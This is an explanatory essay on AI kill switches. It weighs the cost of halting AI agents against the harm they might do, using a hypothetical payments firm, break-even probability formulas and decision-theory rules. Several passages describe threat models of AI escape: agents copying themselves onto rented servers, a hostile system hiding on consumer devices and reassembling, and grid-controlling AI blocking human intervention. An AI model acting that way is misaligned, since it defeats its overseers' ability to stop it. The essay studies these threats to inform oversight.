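# Emergency Brakes for AI: When Stopping a Dangerous System Costs More Than the Danger

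## What an emergency brake is and how it can do harm

An emergency brake is any measure that quickly halts or restricts a process because that process may be causing serious harm. Oil refineries, nuclear reactors and stock exchanges all have them. A kill switch is an emergency brake built into or around an AI system, and in 2026 American lawmakers proposed making such switches compulsory. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes a kill switch as a way for an organisation to shut down processes that it believes are contributing to an ongoing harmful event. The weak point of any emergency brake is that somebody has to act on such a belief before knowing for certain what has gone wrong. They will sometimes stop the wrong thing, or stop the right thing but cause more damage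 than they prevent.

### The payments firm

A hypothetical payments firm runs 300 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own from instructions in ordinary language. The agents are all copies of one model, and they pay wages, suppliers and rent for 20,000 small businesses. At four o'clock on a Friday, an hour before wages are due to go out, the firm's monitor (a second program that reads the agents' records) raises an alarm because seven agents have sent money to accounts that appear nowhere in their instructions. The engineer on duty can think of several explanations. A customer may have changed its suppliers without telling the firm, someone may have hidden false instructions in an invoice that the agents read, or the agents may have begun to pursue something that nobody asked of them. The only switch she trusts stops all 300 agents, and with them every payment.

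If she pulls the brake and the cause turns out to be a new supplier list, that is a false trip, a stop when there was no real threat. If she waits and a thief was steering the agents, that is a missed trip, a failure to stop when the threat was real. Process engineers make the same distinction. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) contrasts a safety function that activates when it isn't needed with one that fails to activate when it is.

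The collateral cost of a stop is the value lost when it also halts harmless activity. Here, that is the lost work of the 293 agents that nobody suspects. This cost does not depend on the diagnosis, so the wages are late whether or not there was a thief.

The engineer may have a gentler option in containment, which means keeping a harmful system from acting further or spreading. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, expressly allows the system to survive, provided that it can no longer operate freely. If the engineer cancels the agents' bank credentials, the agents keep running and her colleagues can study them, but no money moves. This helps the investigation, but an employee waiting for wages is no better off than if the agents had been shut down.

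*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, uses "loss of control" for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. At four o'clock the payments firm has probably not reached that point, since the monitor caught the odd transfers and the switch presumably works. It would reach that point if the agents kept making payments after the engineer pulled the switch. Gruetzemacher adopts a narrower definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires that the system be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. That definition excludes a case in which a thief steers the agents with a doctored invoice, because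 the thief controls them. The engineer has to decide whether to pull the switch before she can tell which of these situations she is in.

Whether an emergency brake does harm depends largely on whether the process it stops has a safe state, a condition in which it does no harm once halted. Some processes have none. A payment system has one for perhaps an hour or two, while the money stays where it is. If the halt lasts for days, some employees miss their rent and some suppliers hold back goods.

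Idle machinery can also be dangerous. In October 2002 a distillation column at the First Chemical Corporation plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, exploded and injured three workers. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that the column had been out of use for five weeks and that staff thought it was isolated. They had left 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene, a raw material for dyes, in the column, and steam leaking through manual valves kept heating the chemical until it decomposed.

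### Four ways a stop can destroy more than it saves

The simplest way an emergency brake can do harm is by stopping a system when the threat was not real. Ye gives three reasons to keep these false trips rare. They stop production needlessly. People then have to investigate and restart the process, which gives them new chances to make mistakes. Operators also lose faith in the safety function and bypass it, sometimes permanently. This last harm continues after the system restarts. After three false alarms on three Fridays, somebody at the payments firm will make the monitor less sensitive or require a manager's approval to use the switch, and the firm will be slower to respond when a threat is real.

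A correct alarm can also lead to a bad stop if the threat is real but small. Suppose the seven agents have been paying certain invoices twice, to an honest supplier's second account, and the supplier will return the money. The monitor was right that the agents departed from their instructions, but the loss is a few thousand pounds, while the stop delays wages at 20,000 businesses. A firm that judged its brake only by counting false and missed trips would count this stop as a success. There is also little agreed guidance on how severe an incident must be to justify a stop. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds in AI companies' published safety frameworks for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response, which leaves whoever is on duty to judge the severity.

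A stop can also do harm by being too wide or lasting too long. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that cutting power to one chip is very different from cutting power to a data centre, and that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage. They say the person giving the order should look for the least disruptive intervention that will still halt the incident. Some products already let the operator choose how much to stop. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. With such a product, the engineer at the payments firm could have stopped seven agents and left 293 at work, though only if she was confident that the trouble was confined to the seven. At the extreme, Gruetzemacher considers shutting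 down power and other critical infrastructure, and expects that this would harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. He would generally not let automatic brakes make decisions of that size, because a false alarm would do so much harm.

A long stop can also do damage, and so can the restart. The CSB cites an industry estimate that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than in normal operation, and a 2010 study of refineries in which startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events accounted for half of all incidents. These figures include planned stops, and the startup estimate goes back to loss data from the early 1990s, so they give only a rough idea of the extra danger after an emergency stop. Restarts are dangerous because people are following procedures they rarely use, on equipment in an unusual condition. At the Bayer CropScience plant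 in Institute, West Virginia, a pressure vessel exploded in August 2008 during a restart after a long outage for an upgrade, and two people died. Despite the time available to prepare, nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment, and the operators had too little training on the new control system.

The worst outcome is a stop that fails to halt the threat and weakens the people responding to it. Suppose the agents at the payments firm had already started copies of themselves on rented servers elsewhere, with their own credentials. The switch stops the 300 agents the firm knows about, but the copies keep running. If the firm's fraud team uses the same model to trace suspicious transfers, it also loses its main tool in the first hour of a theft. Both mechanisms are plausible. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may be ineffective if an AI system gains significant control over resources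 before anyone detects the risk. An online essay, *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, describes a company that relies on an AI model for its cyberdefence. The model's developer receives credible reports that instances of it are planning an attack, but withdrawing the model would leave the company undefended. In the essay's scenario, the developer immediately reroutes the work to an older, weaker model while human experts add their own checks. The older model is a fallback, a simpler or manual way to keep a service running during a stop.

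A stop can also appear to have worked when it has not. Gruetzemacher describes a hostile system that hides pieces of itself on consumers' devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the system when the authorities seem to be relaxing their measures. The scenario is hypothetical, and he concedes that it might require too much computation. His practical point doesn't depend on it. If the authorities lift containment before removing the threat, people face the same danger again after already suffering the harm of one stop.

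### Where brakes are routine, and what AI changes

Emergency brakes are common in industry. Refineries and chemical plants use safety instrumented systems, which combine sensors, a logic unit and valves or switches that stop the process. In one of Ye's examples, three transmitters measure the pressure in a pipe. If at least two of them register 48 bar, the logic unit signals two shutdown valves, either of which can cut the flow on its own. Gruetzemacher lists similar brakes: the SCRAM, which rapidly shuts down a nuclear reactor when its readings leave the safe range; rules that disconnect parts of the electricity grid when its frequency deviates too far from normal; and circuit breakers that pause trading in American shares after a steep fall. Each responds to a quantity that instruments or exchanges already measure, and engineers or regulators decided in advance what the stop would do.

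AI agents are harder to stop, partly because they come in copies. Axios reported that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't shut them down. Copies also make it harder to decide how many agents to stop. Whatever misled seven of the payments firm's agents could also mislead the other 293, which run the same model. That is an argument for stopping all 300, the option that costs the most.

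The speed of AI agents makes it harder to decide carefully whether to stop them. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members from banks, technology firms and universities discussing how agents may shorten decision times so much that kill switches and the usual chain of escalation struggle to keep up. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI adopted in 2026 after the pause. Automated monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That may be quick enough for a training run, but at the payments firm the same process, starting at four o'clock, could last until the wages go out at five.

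Unlike pressure in a pipe, an AI system might react to the brake and try to defeat it. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, which ends once somebody breaks the links between systems, from adversarial loss of control, in which an intelligent opponent adapts to each countermeasure. He recommends automatic brakes that reset quickly for accidents, and a deliberate series of steps for adversaries, which stay in force until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. Axios reports that nobody yet knows whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. MuleSoft tells customers that its kill order holds even if an agent tries to get round it, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

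One response is to put the brake outside the AI. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, proposes withdrawing agents' access to payment networks such as Visa and SWIFT, arguing that an AI system without money cannot do much at scale. The idea is attractive for an agent that buys computing power or hires people. But the invented firm's service is payment, so withdrawing access would be the same blunt switch and would stop the whole service.

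An emergency brake can do harm when people depend on the system it stops. Some members of the Bank of England's consortium gave an example close to the invented one, in which a kill switch shuts off a system and so impedes payments across the financial system. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms were already using AI agents, though trading firms mostly gave them lower-risk operational tasks. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England does not yet treat this use as a systemic risk, but it expects the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, and its Financial Policy Committee has asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. The invented case is therefore somewhat ahead of present practice, and regulators are preparing for it. Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said in June 2026 that the Bank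 was considering both kill switches for trading and arrangements for one bank to take over another's basic functions during a disruption.

When firms rely on a few AI providers, any shutdown by a provider does wider damage. A provider that uses its own kill switch causes an outage for the firms that depend on it. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, one working group warned that trouble could spread between firms within minutes of an outage at an AI provider.

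### Two starting positions

Some people favor stopping an AI system early because a false trip is recoverable and a catastrophe is not. A firm whose Friday payroll is halted by mistake can pay the wages on Monday, with an apology and compensation, but money that has passed through a dozen accounts may never be recovered, and a system that has escaped human control may never come back under it. They also see waiting for proof as a risk, since containment may no longer work by the time the proof arrives. Engineers have long reasoned this way. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, counts an unneeded activation as a "safe failure" because it leaves the equipment in a safe state. The essay on safe fallbacks adds an economic argument that developers left to themselves will stop too seldom, because they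 earn the profits of keeping their AI running while society would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

Others reply that stops also kill people and leave them poorer. A stop may be "recoverable" for the payments firm, but it is less so for an employee evicted over a late rent payment, and not at all where AI controls the dosage of hospital patients' medicines, one of the future uses imagined in the same essay. A needless stop also discredits the brake, so its harms include later emergencies in which nobody pulls the brake or somebody has disconnected it. This view also has precedents in engineering. Lundteigen and Rausand point to OREDA, a database of equipment failures in the oil and gas industry, where unneeded activations are classed as critical failures because of the lost production. They also cite ISO TR 12489, a technical report for the petroleum sector, under which safety and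 production should be explicitly balanced.

The argument from recoverability is strong when the feared harm is permanent and the halted process has a safe state. It is much weaker when the harm can be undone, as with a duplicated invoice, or when stopping is itself harmful, as with a hospital pump. The argument also needs probabilities, because almost any system might conceivably cause a disaster and nobody proposes to halt them all. Anyone deciding whether to stop a system needs a rough estimate of how likely the threat is, how much harm it would do, and how much harm stopping would do. They can then compare the threat's likelihood with the break-even probability, above which stopping has the lower expected loss.

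The payments firm's engineer will also face the choice more than once. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of economies that build agents into their systems. If he is right, the brake's reputation matters more than it would in a single emergency, and preparing fallbacks in advance becomes more worthwhile. People on both sides have reason to want them. Gruetzemacher argues that officials who know a shutdown will do only manageable harm are more likely to order one when it is needed, and the same preparations limit the damage if the alarm is false.

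## Deciding whether a stop is worth its cost

The engineer at the payments firm needs four figures to compare stopping the agents with leaving them alone. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, and H the harm a real threat would do if she did nothing. A stop would prevent only a share e of that harm. It would cost C whether or not the threat is real, and most of C is usually collateral cost. H and C are hard to measure in practice, but invented figures make the logic easier to see.

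### The break-even probability

If the engineer leaves the agents running, the expected loss is p × H. If she stops them, she pays C for certain, and if the threat is real she also loses the share of the harm that the stop fails to prevent. That makes the expected loss C + p × (1 − e) × H. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

C + p × (1 − e) × H < p × H.

Subtracting p × (1 − e) × H from both sides leaves

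C < p × e × H.

She should stop if the harm she can expect to prevent is greater than the cost of stopping. The two are equal at the break-even probability, C / (e × H).

Suppose the firm has grown and now pays the staff of two million businesses. Stopping the agents over a weekend costs $200 million, or $100 for each business. A thief in control of the agents could do $5 billion of harm, and a stop would prevent 80% of it, or $4 billion. The break-even probability is $200 million divided by $4 billion, or 5%.

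| Probability that the threat is real | Expected loss if the agents keep running | Expected loss if the engineer stops them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 million | $220 million |
| 5% | $250 million | $250 million |
| 10% | $500 million | $300 million |
| 50% | $2.5 billion | $700 million |

At 5%, the firm would break even with 19 false trips for every real threat, since 20 stops cost $4 billion and the one correct stop saves $4 billion. An engineer with that record would look incompetent to most of her colleagues. But people also learn to bypass the brake after false trips, and C should include that damage. If it adds $100 million to the cost of each stop, the break-even probability rises to 7.5%.

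The engineer only has to know whether p is above or below 5%. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) gives a similar example. A cybersecurity rule would cost $100 million and its benefits would be between $150 million and $5 billion, but the analysts cannot say where in that range. The regulator should still go ahead, because even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost. In the same way, if the engineer's colleagues put p anywhere from 10% to 40%, they all have reason to stop. If their estimates run from 1% to 10%, the formula alone won't settle whether to stop.

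### Waiting for better evidence

The formula compares stopping now with never stopping. The engineer could also leave the agents running for a while, investigate, and then decide.

Suppose the investigation is certain to show whether the threat is real. If it isn't, which has probability 1 − p, she has avoided C by waiting. If it is, she has allowed some harm, L, that an immediate stop would have prevented. Waiting is better than stopping immediately as long as p × L is less than (1 − p) × C, so L must be less than C × (1 − p) / p.

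At a probability of 10%, that limit is $1.8 billion. How soon losses reach it depends on how quickly the harm grows. The table compares a steady loss of $100 million an hour with two accelerating ones. In the slower of these, the first hour costs $100 million and the losses double every hour. In the faster one, the first 15 minutes cost $100 million and the losses double every 15 minutes.

| Probability that the threat is real | Most that waiting may cost | Longest wait, steady loss | Longest wait, doubling hourly | Longest wait, doubling every 15 minutes |
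|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.8 billion | 18 hours | 4 hours 15 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 30% | $467 million | 4 hours 40 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 50% | $200 million | 2 hours | 1 hour 35 minutes | 24 minutes |

OpenAI's 2026 rule allows up to an hour between detecting something worrying and pausing the work. With the fastest growth in the table, an hour is barely short enough at a probability of 10% and much too long at 30%. These are also upper limits, because few investigations are certain to find the answer. Sunstein also points out that to calculate whether a delay is worthwhile, regulators often need the information they hoped to gain by delaying.

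Evidence usually arrives in pieces. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to use it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* and a companion paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), which describes a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator first decides how much risk she can accept of a false trip and of a missed trip, and those risks determine two thresholds. After every case she updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence so far if the threat is real, divided by its probability if the threat is not real. She stops the agents if the ratio is above the upper threshold, dismisses the alarm if it is below the lower one, and otherwise examines another case. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations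 on average, which is valuable when each observation takes time and the harm is growing.

Suppose the engineer starts with a probability of 2% and phones a customer to ask about one of the strange accounts. If a thief is at work, there is an 80% chance that the customer won't recognise the account. If the customer has changed suppliers, the chance is 20%, since the person who answers may not have heard about the change. An unrecognised account is four times as likely if the threat is real, so if the customer doesn't recognise it, the odds rise from 1:49 to 4:49 and the probability from 2% to about 7.5%.

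That is above the break-even probability, but she should still make a second call if she can do it quickly. Another unrecognised account would raise the probability to about 25%, while a recognised one would bring it back down to 2%. Even if she had to decide right after that call, making it would reduce the expected loss by about $91 million, not counting any harm done during it. Stopping immediately would be better only if the thief could do more than $1.5 billion of preventable harm during the call.

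When good evidence is easy to get, the engineer should require a probability above the break-even figure before she stops the agents. She should also keep investigating when the probability is below that figure. At 2%, for example, she should let the agents run while she gathers more evidence. As evidence takes longer to gather or the harm grows faster, the threshold for stopping the agents and the threshold for ending the investigation move closer together until they meet at the break-even probability.

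Conventional statistical tests assume that the investigator fixes the number of observations in advance, so anyone who keeps checking until the result seems alarming will raise too many false alarms. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) avoids this problem by using a running score. If the auditor's starting assumption is true, the expected score is at most 1 whenever the auditor decides to stop checking, so the chance that it has reached 20 by then is at most 5%. This 5% is the chance of an alarm when nothing is wrong, whereas the engineer's break-even figure concerns the chance that something is wrong, given an alarm. Confusing the two could lead her to stop the system far too readily.

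### When neither choice can be undone

Waiting is also valuable when one of the choices is irreversible. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this idea to environmental economics. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the 1974 model in its simplest form. A planner can develop a piece of land now, or preserve it and decide again in the next period. Development is permanent, and by the next period the planner will know what each choice is worth.

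Suppose that, from next year, building on a wetland will be worth either $10 million more than preserving it or $8 million less, with equal probability. On average, building next year is worth $1 million more. But a planner who waits to learn the answer will build only if building is worth more, and so expects to gain half of $10 million, or $5 million. The $4 million difference is the option value of leaving the wetland alone, so preserving it this year is worth giving up as much as $4 million of this year's profit. Fisher stresses that postponing the decision has this value only because the planner learns something by waiting and can still act on it.

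Both leaving an AI system running and stopping it can do irreversible harm. If copies of the agents may escape beyond recall, there is a case for stopping early, because a stop preserves the choice of whether to run them, much as leaving a wetland undeveloped preserves the choice of whether to build on it. But a stop that halts payments can also bankrupt a supplier, and resuming the payments will not restore the business.

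Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes the same conflict in pollution policy. Environmental damage may be permanent, which favours acting early, because people can't undo the damage if it turns out they did too little. But companies also can't recover the money they spend on equipment to prevent it, which favours waiting in case less was needed. Pindyck adds that neither kind of irreversibility matters without uncertainty, since someone who knew all future costs and benefits would never want to reverse the decision.

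At the payments firm, a short pause may be much easier to undo than a long one. Suppose an hour's pause costs only $10 million, because the wages can still go out that evening, and the investigation takes an hour whether or not the agents are paused. Pausing is then better than investigating while the agents run if p × L is more than $10 million. If losses run at a steady $100 million an hour, p must be above 10%. If losses double every 15 minutes, the agents could do $1.5 billion of harm in the hour, and a p of about 0.7% is enough. The engineer could therefore be right to order an hour's pause at a probability far too low to justify stopping for the weekend.

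She must also be able to learn during the pause. If she shuts the agents down and loses their working memory, she may know no more at the end of the hour than at the start. Cancelling their bank credentials instead would preserve that memory.

### Catastrophe and precaution

So far H has been a single figure, but a real threat might do anything from trivial to enormous harm, and H is then an average. For some threats, that average depends almost entirely on the worst possibilities. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of losing $5 billion, and a loss ten times as large is always one-fifth as likely. The $5 billion loss adds $250 million to the expected harm, a $50 billion loss (1 in 100) adds $500 million, and a $500 billion loss (1 in 500) adds $1 billion. The contribution doubles with each further tenfold increase in the loss. Unless something limits the losses, the expected harm is infinite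 and the break-even probability is zero, so the rule would justify any stop, whatever it cost.

Economists call such a distribution fat-tailed. In Weitzman's (2009) *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, a tail is fat if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman argued that catastrophes outside human experience tend to have fat tails because people cannot gather enough data to rule out the extremes. For climate change, his main example, he estimated that if governments tightened their policies only gradually, warming would have roughly a 5% chance of exceeding 10°C in about two centuries and roughly a 1% chance of exceeding 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain".

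Weitzman then asked how much a society should pay to protect itself. Under common assumptions about how much worse losses become as people grow poorer, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite, a result he called the Dismal Theorem. To get a finite answer, he had to put a value on avoiding the end of civilisation, and the answer depended heavily on that value. He concluded that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis deserves little trust until the analyst has examined extreme, very unlikely outcomes.

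William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that Weitzman's theorem depends on very strong assumptions, including that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under that assumption, they should pay even if the probability of a collision were one in a hundred billion billion. Societies do not behave like this, and he suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

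The theorem also requires either a very fat tail or very strong aversion to risk. Nordhaus tested this with falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Large falls were common, with output dropping by at least 15% in about 11% of the overlapping ten-year periods. But the frequency of falls declined quickly enough as their size increased that he estimated the theorem would hold only if people were more averse to risk than economists normally observe.

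These data are better evidence about wars and depressions than about an AI system that has escaped all human control. A country in Nordhaus's sample could trade with the rest of the world or receive aid from it, and no economic series includes an extinction. Nordhaus lists "robotic enslavement", alongside asteroids and financial meltdowns, among the possibilities that justify careful attention to tail events. The dispute hardly matters for an ordinary theft at the payments firm, because the thief can take only the money within reach. It matters if the agents might escape and do something much worse, because H then has no obvious upper limit.

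Some people would apply a precautionary principle to such threats. In 1998, a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued the Wingspread Declaration, which called for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even when the science was incomplete. It put the burden of proof on whoever proposed a potentially harmful activity. Applied to AI, this would mean stopping a suspect system until its operator could show that it was safe.

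Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every course, including inaction, creates some risk. Stopping a hospital's AI system also threatens health, so the same principle would require proof that the stop was safe. Sunstein argues that the principle seems clear only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than forgone benefits, focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect its probability, and miss a restriction's effects on the rest of the system. He accepts that spending heavily against a small chance of disaster can make sense, for example against terrorism.

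His objection also limits what anyone can conclude from Weitzman's argument. The losses from stopping can have a fat tail too. A halt in payments might start a run on the banks, which might start a depression. If the expected losses from stopping and from continuing are both infinite, comparing them gives no answer. Anyone who wants to stop a system because it might cause a catastrophe therefore has to argue that stopping it would make a catastrophe less likely overall.

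### When the brake barely works

Nordhaus makes a related point that applies to every emergency brake. If no policy can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, those strikes should not affect the choice of policy, even if they make the future look terrible. Only the preventable harm, e × H, counts in the formula, so a larger H does not justify a stop that would not reduce that harm.

The break-even probability rises quickly as a stop becomes less effective. With the payments firm's other figures unchanged, it is 5% when e is 0.8, 10% when e is 0.4 and 40% when e is 0.1. It reaches 100% when e is 0.04. Below that value of e, the stop costs more than it saves even if the threat is certainly real.

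We have good reason to expect a low e in some of the most alarming cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the simple case for shutdown assumes people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Those conditions can hold for one model on known computers, but they may fail when a process runs through several systems and organisations, or when other people have already acted on the AI's output. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers shutdown fairly straightforward if an AI system is confined to data centres, but finds it unclear whether shutdown is technically feasible at all if the system has spread widely across personal computers. It suggests further research into measures such as cutting parts of the electricity grid and disabling electronics over a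 wide area with electromagnetic pulses. These would increase C enormously, while e would remain doubtful.

If the engineer is unsure about e, she can often use its average. Suppose the stop is equally likely to prevent 80% of the harm or, because copies are already running elsewhere, none of it. The average is 0.4, and the break-even probability is 10%. This shortcut fails if the stop works worst against the greatest threats. Suppose a real threat has a 90% chance of being an ordinary thief who would do $1 billion of harm, 90% of it preventable, and a 10% chance of being an escaped system that would do $41 billion of harm, 5% of it preventable. The average harm, H, is still $5 billion, most of it from the escaped system, and the average of e is about 0.8, so the shortcut gives a break-even probability of about 5%. But the preventable harm averages only about $1 billion, most of it from the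 thief, so the correct figure is nearly 20%.

When a stop makes a real threat worse, for instance by disabling the fraud team's own tools, e is negative. If e were −0.1 and the threat were real, the stop would add $500 million of harm on top of its $200 million cost. No value of p could justify it, and a higher p would strengthen the case against it. The engineer would need another brake, such as asking the receiving banks to freeze the accounts.

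### What the rule leaves out

The formula adds up losses regardless of who suffers them. A three-day delay might mean that a large supplier loses some interest and a cleaner loses her flat, and the two losses could count equally in C. A firm that wanted to protect people with no savings could give their losses more weight. It could also compensate them afterwards, although that might not get the cleaner her flat back.

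A decision-maker's share of the losses also affects whether they stop the system. Suppose the payments firm would bear the whole $200 million cost of a stop but only a tenth of the $4 billion of preventable harm, with its customers bearing the rest. The break-even probability is then 50% for the firm, compared with 5% for society as a whole. An official whom the public would blame for a theft but hardly at all for late wages has the opposite incentive. If the official counts all of the preventable harm but only a tenth of the cost of a stop, the break-even probability falls to 0.5%. Both could use the formula honestly and still make decisions that are bad for everyone else.

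When both the stop and the threat would kill people, the engineer can compare the numbers of deaths. If shutting down hospital pumps would kill three patients but prevent 60 deaths in a real attack, the break-even probability is 5%, as in the payments case. If the stop costs money and the threat would kill people, she has to put a monetary value on preventing a death, or at least decide whether the value needed to justify the stop is plausible. Many people also think it is worse to kill three patients by switching off their pumps than to let an attacker kill three others. The formula treats these deaths as equal, so a hospital that disagrees would have to add its own limits on what staff may do.

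The hardest omission to correct is uncertainty about p. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Sunstein takes the problem seriously and repeats an example from the philosopher Jon Elster: a political scientist could be made to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. The chance that a new kind of AI system is pursuing something its owners never intended may be more like that probability than like the chance of a fire. Break-even analysis still helps if people can give a credible range for p that lies entirely on one side of the threshold, but not if the range runs from almost zero to almost one.

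### Choosing without a probability

Some decision rules don't require p. Under maximin, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, she chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the loss she suffers minus the loss she would have suffered under the best choice for the situation that turned out to be real.

| Choice at the payments firm | Loss if the threat is real | Loss if it is not | Largest regret |
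|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agents | $1.2 billion | $200 million | $200 million |
| Leave them running | $5 billion | $0 | $3.8 billion |

Minimizing the worst possible loss and minimizing the largest regret both lead to stopping the agents. A stop loses at most $1.2 billion, while letting the agents run could lose $5 billion. The largest regret from stopping is $200 million, the cost of a false trip, compared with $3.8 billion for a missed trip. Minimizing expected cost leads to a stop only if p, the probability that the danger is real, is above 5%. At 1%, the agents would keep running under this rule but would still be stopped under the other two. Over a hundred such alarms, those stops would cost $20 billion and save an expected $4 billion.

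The two rules give different answers when a stop is very expensive. If the agents handled payments for the whole financial system and a stop cost $3 billion, stopping them would still be the maximin choice, since the worst loss would be $4 billion instead of $5 billion. The minimax regret choice would be to leave them running, because a false trip would now cause a regret of $3 billion and a missed trip only $1 billion.

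Maximin is defensible in special circumstances. The philosopher John Rawls thought it plausible when people cannot assign probabilities, care little about what they would gain beyond the guaranteed minimum, and face an alternative they could hardly accept. As Sunstein recounts, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. The payments firm does not meet Rawls's conditions, because its customers care a great deal about the wages that a stop would delay. Sunstein worries that eliminating the worst case may impose high costs, give up very large benefits or create new risks that are just as uncertain.

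Minimax regret probably leads to stopping too often, even though it counts the harm of a needless stop. In a choice like this one, it means stopping whenever the break-even probability is below 50%. The engineer would do the same if she compared the expected harm of stopping and of not stopping, and assumed that the threat was as likely to be real as not. Sunstein calls treating unknown possibilities as equally likely "essentially arbitrary", and the criticism applies here too. Most alarms are probably less than 50% likely to be real, but the rule ignores this.

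Minimax regret is more useful when people can agree on a range. Suppose the engineer's colleagues will say only that p lies between 1% and 10%. If she stops the agents and the true figure is 1%, she has spent $200 million to prevent an expected $40 million of harm, a regret of $160 million. If she leaves them running and the true figure is 10%, she has saved $200 million but allowed an expected $400 million of preventable harm, a regret of $200 million. The second regret is larger, so she should stop. With a range from 1% to 8%, the second regret falls to $120 million, and she should leave the agents running. The rule amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range with the break-even probability. The decision can depend on whether the most worried colleague says 8% or 10%, so the engineer should ask that colleague for reasons before she acts on the number.

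## Putting figures on the threat and on the stop

The payments example uses invented figures for the harm a thief would do and for the cost of a stop. In a real emergency, somebody has to estimate both. The threat is usually harder to estimate, because most of the disasters an AI system might cause have never happened. Stops happen often enough that economists and insurers have estimated what many of them cost, though the high end of one firm's estimate for a single outage can be fifteen times the low end.

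### Turning an AI scenario into dollars

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the safety lab Apollo Research, tries to estimate the cost of AI disasters that other researchers had described. The team reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, but only 12 were specific enough to put a price on. For six of these, the team borrowed an existing estimate for a similar event, and for the other six it made its own rough calculation.

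The Playbook's cost estimates range from $3 billion for a theft to $543.5 trillion for human extinction, and some have little evidence behind them. The theft scenario mentions only that an AI system steals "billions of dollars", so the Playbook uses $3 billion as a cautious estimate, with a range of $2 billion to $5 billion. For a pandemic that kills 25% to 35% of humanity, it values each life at $50,000, following the jurist Richard Posner, and arrives at $120 trillion. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that value, the pandemic would cost at least $24,000 trillion, or 44 times the Playbook's figure for extinction.

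These are estimates of H, the harm if the disaster happens. Stix and colleagues deliberately give no probabilities, so anyone using the break-even formula would still need to find both p and the share of the harm that a stop could prevent.

### The value of lost load

Among the 12 scenarios, the cost of the blackout is the easiest to check. In the original story, American utilities hand much of the grid to AI systems that pursue a badly chosen target. The systems impose longer and more frequent blackouts, and some eventually block human intervention.

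Stix and colleagues priced the missing electricity using the value of lost load, the estimated economic loss for each unit of electricity that customers demand but don't receive. The Alaska Center for Energy and Power's *Value of Lost Load (VOLL)* defines it as what customers would pay to avoid an outage or accept as compensation for one. Stix and colleagues took their prices from Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), a survey for the operator of most of the Texas grid. Each respondent considered eight hypothetical outages that differed in season, starting time, length and warning. The analysts then estimated what households would pay to avoid an outage and what businesses expected one to cost them.

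The table gives the results in dollars per megawatt-hour (roughly the electricity an American home uses in a month). The last column multiplies the average by the length of the outage, assuming customers would have used a steady one megawatt.

| Length of outage | Households | Small businesses | Larger businesses | Average | Whole outage, per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $3,964 | $666,907 | $22,721 | $35,685 | $36,000 |
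| 2 hours | $3,303 | $407,229 | $12,783 | $21,326 | $43,000 |
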